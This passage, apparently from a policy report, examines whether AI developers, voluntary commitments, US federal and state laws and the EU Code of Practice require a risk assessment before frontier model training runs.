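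A 15-point warning margin on this scale would have covered the jump from Gemini 3.8 Flash but not the one from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which shows why the margin has to be set according to the interval between tests. The index does not measure dangerous abilities, so it can't be used to determine whether Argon passed a CCL unnoticed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments of Argon against the thresholds for weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. The main findings of the AI research assessment are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. None of these assessments has a separate section on what Google expected before training Argon, so readers have no obvious place to start comparing a forecast with the results.

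If AI began to speed up Google's research as a whole, the company's past gains would be a less reliable guide to the next one. A warning margin based on those gains would then be more likely to be too small.

Google has made its threshold for the acceleration of AI research less forward-looking. In version 1.0, a model met the threshold if it "could" significantly accelerate AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, a model met it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, with a doubling as the example. Since version 3.0, the model must already have been used in this way and progress must already have accelerated, and Google no longer gives a figure. Anthropic's corresponding threshold can be met if the acceleration is only expected. Google can foresee the acceleration only through its alert threshold, which version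 3.0 allowed it to base on its own rate of progress instead of test scores. Google does not specify in the framework how fast that progress would have to be.

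## The Seoul commitments to assess risk before and during training

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own safety framework. On 21 May 2024, they and 13 other companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, including before training. The commitments are voluntary, and each company can decide when the promise about training applies.

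### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other signatories as Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China.

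In the first of the eight commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to assess risk across a model's lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close a model is to them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will develop it further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that level. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

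In the seventh commitment, companies promise to publish how they carry out the others, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

Assessment before deployment has no such qualification. For training, a signatory can decide whether a run needs an assessment, how thorough it should be and how early to do it. A company that starts a run without one can say that none was appropriate. The commitments cover only frontier models, so developers' many small trial runs would be exempt even without it. The qualification may reflect how unreliable forecasts were in 2024.

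The weaker duty also undermines the promise not to develop a dangerous model. A company that first learns of an intolerable risk by testing a finished model has already developed that model. It can still stop further work and refuse to release the model, but only an assessment before training could have prevented its development.

### Where the wording came from

The first forerunner of the Seoul commitments was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. It contained nothing about assessment before training. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy group, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven later signed at Seoul. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, according to the White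 House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) ties its main commitments to public release. Companies promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities "for all major public releases" of models more powerful than any then available, and to publish a report on each significant release. Only the promise to protect unreleased model weights clearly applied before release.

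The idea of a check before training entered the summit series through the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before the first summit at Bletchley Park. The government presented the document as a menu of possible practices and stressed that it was not policy. The document recommended assessing risk before development, in case someone steals or leaks the model. Like Shevlane and colleagues five months earlier, it proposed testing existing models before the training run and running more tests during training. The tests during training would also reveal errors in the developer's predictions.

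The UK paper also described how developers would report to government. Before training, a developer would describe the model, its data and the most compute it planned to use, and give evidence from small models that the full run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would also list the dangerous capabilities it predicted and explain why the run was safe enough to carry out. During training, it would report any dangerous capabilities that emerged and whether it had expected them, which would have let officials compare the forecast with the result.

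Little of this remained in the Seoul text. The UK paper had recommended risk assessments before developing and deploying new models, and "as appropriate throughout the life cycle". The Seoul text instead applied "as appropriate" to the assessment before training, and it dropped the list of things to report. But it went further than the UK government's statement on safety testing at Bletchley, which had called for tests before and after deployment.

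### Belfield's eight kinds of information

The Seoul text does not specify what a company should tell anyone before a training run. Belfield (2025) proposed an answer in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* by reading the first and seventh commitments together. The paper, published a month before the Paris summit, lists eight kinds of information to share.

| Information before the run | Use to a government | Reason to limit publication |
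|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule tests and security support | Rivals could guess the release date |
| Expected compute | See whether the run crosses a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Training data, such as any biological sequences | Look for specific dangers | Good data is a commercial advantage |
| Expected capability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Prepare for the model's effects | Reveals likely performance |
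| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company would notice surprises | Could expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the data centres | Confirm that no run is secret, and help protect the site | Reveals costs and might attract attacks |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Judge the protection against theft and sabotage | Details help attackers |
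| Who will test the model, with what resources and time | Judge how rigorous the tests will be | Little, since companies disclose much of this later |

Belfield points out that a government can check several of these against one another, because training time, compute, data and capability should be roughly in proportion. The earlier example run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 days on 100,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed. If the company declared 84 days on the same chips, an official could ask whether the chips would run at a sixth of their peak speed, also do other work, or perform three times the declared compute.

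Expected capability is harder to check. A company that plans to use ten times the compute of its last model but forecasts hardly any improvement would need to explain why. But scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict dangerous abilities, and a better training method may barely show in the dates, data or compute. A developer that honestly underestimated such a method would still submit four figures that are consistent with each other. The cross-check is therefore better at catching careless or dishonest declarations than mistaken forecasts. Belfield accepts that surprises will happen, which is why the list includes plans for monitoring.

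Belfield would decide what to publish case by case. Full security details are the clearest example of information to share only with governments. A company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government how it protects the model's weights. The exact location of a data centre might also stay private, although Belfield doubts that secrecy will last, since satellite images can show gas turbines and power connections. When deciding whether to publish dates, compute, data and capability, a company would have to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit to everyone who could use the information to prepare, including schools and job centres. Telling the public or a government should not raise competition law problems, but private exchanges between rivals might.

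Belfield says the extra work would be small because companies already hold all this information. That is surely true of dates, compute and data centres, but it is true of expected capability only if the company has made a forecast, and the published frameworks give little assurance that companies make them.

### Who published a framework

Many signatories missed the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a civil-society tracker's assessment of the original 16 signatories, made after 10 February 2025. According to the tracker, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

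The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations joined on 7 February 2025, and there are now 20 signatories. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of them. Ten were original signatories, and the other two were the newcomers Magic and NVIDIA. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and the newcomers 01.AI and Minimax had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Concordia AI have since written the framework for open-weight models.

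Companies could publish a framework without saying much about training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes nine of the 12 companies on when they test models, and lists nothing on this from Cohere, NVIDIA or xAI. Microsoft and Amazon promised tests during training, and Anthropic promised to monitor pretraining if its security fell behind. None of the quoted passages sets out a procedure for assessing a planned training run before it starts, though METR's quotations are selective and the frameworks may contain more elsewhere. OpenAI came closest, because a forecast could lead it to test an unfinished model or add safeguards during development. Google DeepMind had already removed a clause on assessment before training that echoed the Seoul wording.

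More companies addressed the promise to stop development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none, although all four companies had committed at Seoul to set out a process for doing so.

### How the frameworks scored

Risk-management researchers graded the same 12 frameworks as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that work, with each of the four areas counting for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed every score. Firm promises scored higher than vague wording such as "may consider".

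| Company | Overall score | When the framework calls for tests, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | At a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of post-training gains |
| OpenAI | 33% | Before external release, and earlier if forecasts justify it |
| G42 | 24% | Throughout the lifecycle |
| Meta | 21% | On a first saved copy of the model |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Before first release, and after material gains |
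| Microsoft | 18% | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Amazon | 18% | During training and before deployment |
| xAI | 16% | No schedule |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No schedule |
| Magic | 11% | After a run, once the model passes a coding benchmark |
| Naver | 10% | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Cohere | 8% | No schedule |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Anthropic received 100% for how often it tests its models and Naver received 90%, while seven of the 12 companies received 10% or less. Naver's overall score was still low, which shows that a good testing schedule adds little to the total.

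The scores measure what companies wrote, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the companies behave. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A company could also earn points for having a threshold that is far too high. Graders can disagree, too. These researchers gave xAI half marks for its policy on halting development, but METR had found no such policy. The organisation that produced the scores had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The ranking is also out of date. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic alone has issued five newer versions of its policy.

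### After the deadline

The Seoul text contains no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or publishes a poor framework, and it gives no one the job of judging compliance. The deadline was the Paris summit, and outside groups counted the companies that met it. India was to host the next summit in February 2026, but the commitments gave India no power over companies that had failed to meet them.

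That same month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise not to train a dangerous model without safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. Signatories may change how they meet the commitments if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did at length, but the new approach is still supposed to meet them. Anthropic could argue that its approach does, because companies set their own thresholds and may base them on any relevant risk factor, which could include how much danger competitors are already creating.

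Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. California has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

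## American rules that apply before training, proposed and enacted

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides whether a training run needs an assessment. American officials and legislators tried to replace some of that discretion with rules. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about planned runs, but President Donald Trump revoked the order. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to judge, before training, whether a model could be dangerous. The governor vetoed a weaker version of the bill. State laws passed since then rely mainly on published safety policies and reports.

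### Notice of planned runs

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models. The order called these dual-use foundation models and defined them partly by their abilities, such as substantially helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Because a company cannot be sure before training whether its model will meet that definition, the order set interim compute thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

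A company above the threshold had to report its planned and ongoing training, how it protected that training from attackers, who held the model's weights, and how its existing models had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips, so the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have fallen just short, although the training run itself would have had to be reported. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

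The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email the bureau in the middle of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After reporting a run, a company with no further plans would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

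Most frontier developers plan far enough ahead that the bureau would have had several months' notice. But a faster company could have finished training before its report was due. If it decided on the example run on 16 April and started on 1 May, the 28-day run would end on 29 May, and its next report would not be due until 15 July.

The order and the proposed rule required notice, but neither let officials refuse a training run or made a company wait for the bureau's reply. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The bureau planned to use the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of some models.

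Neither text explicitly required a forecast of a model's abilities. The bureau's questions had to cover planned training, security, test results for existing models, and "other information" about safety and national security risks. The bureau could perhaps have used that last category to ask what a company expected from its next model. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

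Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before the bureau had finalized its rule.

### SB 1047 as introduced

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to determine, before training a "covered model", whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

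Under one route in the bill, a developer could reach a positive determination if the planned model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than either a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a positive determination. The developer would then certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that could not rule out danger could still train the model, but it first needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. After training, it would test the model, and good results could free the developer from some later duties. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar approach the same year, in which uncertainty leads to precautions that the developer might later drop.

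A separate clause would have barred a developer from training a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of these disasters. This was a lower standard than ruling out danger, since a developer could have accepted some risk if its safeguards were good. But the developer would still have had to judge that risk before training the model.

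The developer would make both judgements itself, so the bill did not require a licence. The Frontier Model Division would receive certificates and review annual reports, but could not block a training run. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, either of which would be hard to show before training had begun.

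Developers would also have needed a forecast to know whether the bill applied to them. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The benchmark criterion would have covered efficient small models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but companies below the threshold would have had to predict their models' scores before training.

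*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March version, describes an addition that protected developers who made honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly determined in good faith that a model would be safe would still count as compliant, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The change was sensible, because without it a careful developer would have had little reason to risk making such a determination.

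### Why the legislature dropped the forecast

The forecast became optional in April 2024. The California Legislature's amended *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) replaces "require" with "authorize" and changes the positive safety determination to a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim the exemption if it had reasonable assurance that the model would be safe, or decline it and take the bill's precautions.

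In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives two reasons. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". It also quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the requirement a "perpetual catch-22" because developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had shown it was safe.

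The Chamber was right that a developer could rarely prove a new model safe in advance, but wrong about what would happen as a result. Under every version of the bill, a developer without a positive determination or an exemption could still train the model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. By June, the bill no longer required developers to attempt the determination.

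The committee argued more persuasively that the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from its requirements. An exemption also rewards developers for low forecasts, as in Avin's licensing proposal. The threat of perjury would have deterred outright lies, but a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that an optimistic prediction was dishonest.

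Meta opposed the bill on related grounds. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". This was a fair description of forecasting in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank also quoted in the committee's analysis, reached the opposite conclusion. It listed the difficulty of predicting what new systems can do among its reasons for having rules ready in advance, and warned that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly be too late.

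Removing the exemption probably changed little for the most advanced models. According to the committee, 10²⁶ operations was about ten times what the largest existing models had used. A company would be unlikely to spend $100 million on such a run if it expected the result to do worse than an existing model on every benchmark. The exemption would have been more useful years later, to companies well behind the frontier.

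The same amendments removed the duty to refrain from training, which was the greater loss for anyone who wanted a check before training. The Senate had approved the bill 32 to 1 with that duty still in it. In its analysis, the committee explains at length why it reworded the similar duty not to release a dangerous model into a clear prohibition, but it gives no separate reason for dropping the duty on training.

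| | Introduced, February 2024 | Amended, before the June hearing | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement about the planned model | Required | Optional, in return for an exemption | None |
| Security, shutdown capability and protocol before training | Unless the developer could rule out danger | Unless the developer claimed the exemption | Always |
| If an unreasonable risk remained | No training and no release | No training and no release | No release, and no use except for training and evaluation |

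### The version that passed

The later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists what a developer must do "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. The developer must secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and put a safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol must describe how the developer will test the model and when it would carry out a shutdown, which includes stopping training. The developer must also put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and send one to the attorney general.

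A developer could do all this without predicting the model's capabilities. The protocol did have to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care "to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This kept a weaker form of the original idea, because a developer could hardly plan to avoid such a model without some expectation of what the training run would produce. But the text did not require the developer to write that expectation down, give it a probability or show it to anyone.

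The bill had become stricter in one respect. The original version required safeguards before "commercial, public, or widespread use", so a company could have used a new model internally on a small scale without them. The version that passed required an assessment before any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Before letting its engineers write code with a new model, a company would have had to assess whether the model could cause a disaster, and it could not have used the model if the risk was unreasonable. The legislature had moved the main check from before training to before internal deployment, which still comes before release.

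The definition of a covered model no longer depended on a benchmark forecast. A new model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at the average cloud prices when training started. The example run needs about 67 million chip-hours, so it would exceed the cost threshold only if an H100 cost more than about $1.50 an hour. As chips became cheaper, the law would have covered fewer runs of a given size. The Assembly committee recognised this and noted that changing the cost threshold might need new legislation.

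SB 1047 would also have regulated the owners of large computing clusters. According to the committee's analysis, if a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the owner would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down the machines. A company other than the developer would therefore have had some knowledge of a training run before it started. The owner would have had to keep the records for seven years, but to share them with the state only if asked.

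### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

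The small but capable o1-mini, which OpenAI had released that same month, lent some support to his first objection. But this is a reason to cover more models, and it does not show that the largest ones are safe without rules. His second objection applies to harms that depend on how customers use a product, but not to the theft of an unreleased model, which is equally dangerous whatever the developer intended it for.

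Mowshowitz made a broader version of this reply in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He thought the state had to either ensure that developers build powerful systems safely or restrict what people do with systems that may be unsafe. He considered the second option unworkable because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not explain the phrase, but it seems to mean studying how abilities grow from one model to the next, which a developer also needs to do to make a forecast.

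### California's SB 53

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety legislation and SB 1047 a stricter version of it. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026.

California's SB-53 does not require developers to file or decide anything before an individual training run. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, report critical safety incidents, and publish a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties. Only the last of these duties arises with each new model, and it falls due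 after training.

A developer that keeps a new model for its own staff does not have to publish that report. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, its framework must still explain how it governs internal use of its frontier models and secures weights it has not released. The company must also submit regular summaries of its internal assessments of catastrophic risk to state officials, who may learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does. SB 1047 would have required the company to pass a test before its engineers started using the model, but this law does not.

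SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers an earlier stage of a model's development than its deadlines do. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the definition includes foreseeable and material risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, including the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A framework that ignored the dangers of training would therefore be hard to defend, but a company can wait until halfway through a training run, or the end of it, to look for them.

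### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a news report, says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Large developers can already register with the state. Officials will learn from registration which companies train frontier models, but none of the duties in the report, including registration, depends on the start of a training run.

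New York's governor and legislature agreed to bring the act close to California's law, so it probably deals with internal deployment the same way, through the framework.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state law had required this. Because the audits are annual and not timed to training runs, one may take place before a run, during it or long after. If the audits cover internal deployment, the auditor could be the only independent person to see how a company handles a model it never releases.

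### Federal policy in 2026

Federal policy has also focused on the period before release. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that developers may give the government access to such a model 30 days before its planned release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight, without formal licences or compulsory clearance.

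A review 30 days before release comes after training and possibly after weeks of internal use. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share details of how the review works only with companies that might take part, so the public cannot tell whether officials ask those companies about their next training run.

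In September, the White House followed this with the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

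These deadlines apply to the companies regardless of what they are training. Anthropic expects to start its postponed pretraining run in January, so it should have an auditor by then, but the standards may not be ready. Those standards could include a check before training, since internal controls would naturally cover a decision to start a large run.

The two main bills in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act, would not require a developer to get permission before a training run. Amodei's November 2026 proposal goes further and would let the government block risky training.

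### When a company's own promise becomes law

SB 53 may still affect decisions about training, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write and publish. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that violations can lead to civil penalties. If a company's published framework includes a promise like OpenAI's to add safeguards when it forecasts a Critical model, or Anthropic's to delay development in some cases, California can penalise the company for breaking it.

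This gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to assess every run, and to postpone it if the forecast is bad, creates a duty that a court can apply, while a promise to assess runs "where appropriate" is much harder for a court to apply. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise about training the month after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law caused the change, but any company writing a framework now has to consider how a prosecutor could use each sentence.

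A legislature could remove the incentive to keep frameworks vague on this point by requiring every large developer to record a forecast before each major run, while letting the company decide whether to proceed. SB 1047 came close to such a rule in its first version, but it tied the forecast to a demanding safety standard and, after April, to an exemption. The Chamber's objection would have been much weaker against a duty to record an honest estimate, including any admission that the developer could not rule out a dangerous ability.

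## The check before training in the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer planning a large enough training run must notify the European Commission. The United States dropped a similar rule in January 2025. The Act also requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. The second draft of the Code included a separate risk assessment before the final training run. The third draft moved this assessment into the planning of the model, and the final version, from July 2025, has no separate assessment before training.

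### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must test these models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also assess and reduce risks that may come from the "development, placing on market, or use" of the models. The word "development" gives the EU a legal basis to address risks that arise before release.

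The Act does not explain how to make this assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "it is unclear what that means in practice". The Code is supposed to supply the missing detail.

Article 52 of the Act gives developers two weeks to tell the Commission that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the threshold above which the Act presumes a model is among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that developers should estimate the model's total training compute before they start a large pretraining run.

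A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must keep checking during training. With the permitted error of 30%, a run estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use 1.17 × 10²⁵. If the developer sees during training that the run will pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission then. Some capable models may never reach the threshold, because a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one can leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

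In the notice, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the example run, and explains how it made the estimate. The developer does not have to predict what the model will be able to do.

The duty to assess risks starts later than the duty to notify. The Commission says Article 55 applies once a model meets the legal condition, usually by passing 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run would reach that threshold after just over two days. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which it says begins at the start of the large pretraining run. On either reading, the Act does not clearly require a risk assessment before the run begins.

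The Act's rules also apply only to a "provider", a developer that places its model on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to deliver a service to its customers. A company that used a model only for its own research might still fall outside the rules, although internal research is one of the main reasons to want a check before training.

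### A forecast that can exempt a model

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should not count as having systemic risk. The Commission asks the developer to include the model's benchmark results in this argument or, if the model is not finished, a forecast of them, for example from scaling laws. It also strongly advises the developer to describe the architecture, the data, the training methods and the tools it expects the model to use.

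An exemption like this rewards low forecasts, as Avin's licensing proposal and the first version of California's SB 1047 would have done. The EU protects against this better, because the Commission decides whether the model is exempt and the developer has to prove its case. Applying for the exemption does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission grants it, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong.

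The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so a developer cannot argue that rivals will have overtaken its model by the time of release. The developer also cannot point to good safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

The forecast is therefore useful mainly to companies some way behind the frontier. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would struggle to show that the model will be mediocre, and might not want to tell its investors that it will be. As a result, the Commission will receive few predictions about the models that matter most unless developers volunteer them.

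### The second and third drafts

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, civil society groups and representatives of EU governments, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
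|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | At the latest before the final training run | Begins during planning, at the latest four weeks after notice | No separate requirement |
| Safety framework | Ready before the final training run | In place at the latest four weeks after notice | Confirmed at the latest four weeks after notice and two weeks before release |
| Tests during training | At set milestones, such as every two- to fourfold rise in effective compute | At milestones that the developer documents before training | Lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies |
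| Looking ahead during training | More evidence if the model might reach a high risk tier before the next milestone | Safeguards ready before the model reaches a tier that needs them | Action if the risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had a measure called "Before training". Developers would assess risks "at the latest before starting a final training run", and possibly earlier, while designing the model. The assessment would focus on "preparation, forecasting and security mitigations". By the start of the run, developers would need to have a safety framework ready to use, to have designed and tried out their tests, and to have told the people running those tests when to expect the model.

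These preparations were concrete enough for an official to check, but the forecasting was not, because the measure did not specify what the developer should predict about the planned model or how confident the developer had to be. A developer could have met the forecasting requirement with a paragraph of general expectations.

The second draft also proposed tests during training, for example at every two- to fourfold rise in effective compute. The choice between two and four makes a large difference. Suppose the developer of the 28-day example run keeps the same methods throughout, so that effective compute rises at the same rate as raw compute, and runs the last test at the end of training. With fourfold steps, the previous test would be on day 7, leaving 21 days of training without one. Twofold steps would add a test on day 14. The drafters allowed wider gaps early in training and narrower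 ones later, which is sensible because the last few of these steps account for most of a run's compute.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check before training with a measure on "planning development". The measure applied to developers planning to train a model that they knew, or could reasonably foresee, would fall under the systemic risk rules. They had to have a framework in place, start applying it to the planned model, and "start to assess and, as necessary, mitigate systemic risks".

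The deadline was now four weeks after the developer notified the Commission, rather than the start of the training run as in the second draft. This was stricter for developers that gave notice several months ahead, since they had to begin the assessment long before training, but looser for those that gave notice just before the run, since they could start training first. In both cases, the developer only had to begin the assessment by the deadline and could finish it later.

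The third draft's rules for the training run itself were more demanding. The developer had to define and document its milestones before training. It could base them on compute, on measures such as training loss, or on development stages, such as giving the model internet access. It also needed a way to notice changes serious enough to justify a pause.

At each milestone, the developer had to judge whether it could reasonably foresee the model reaching a new systemic risk tier before the next milestone. A systemic risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk that the developer uses to decide whether a model is acceptable. If the developer lacked adequate safeguards for a tier it foresaw, it had to put them in place before the model reached that tier.

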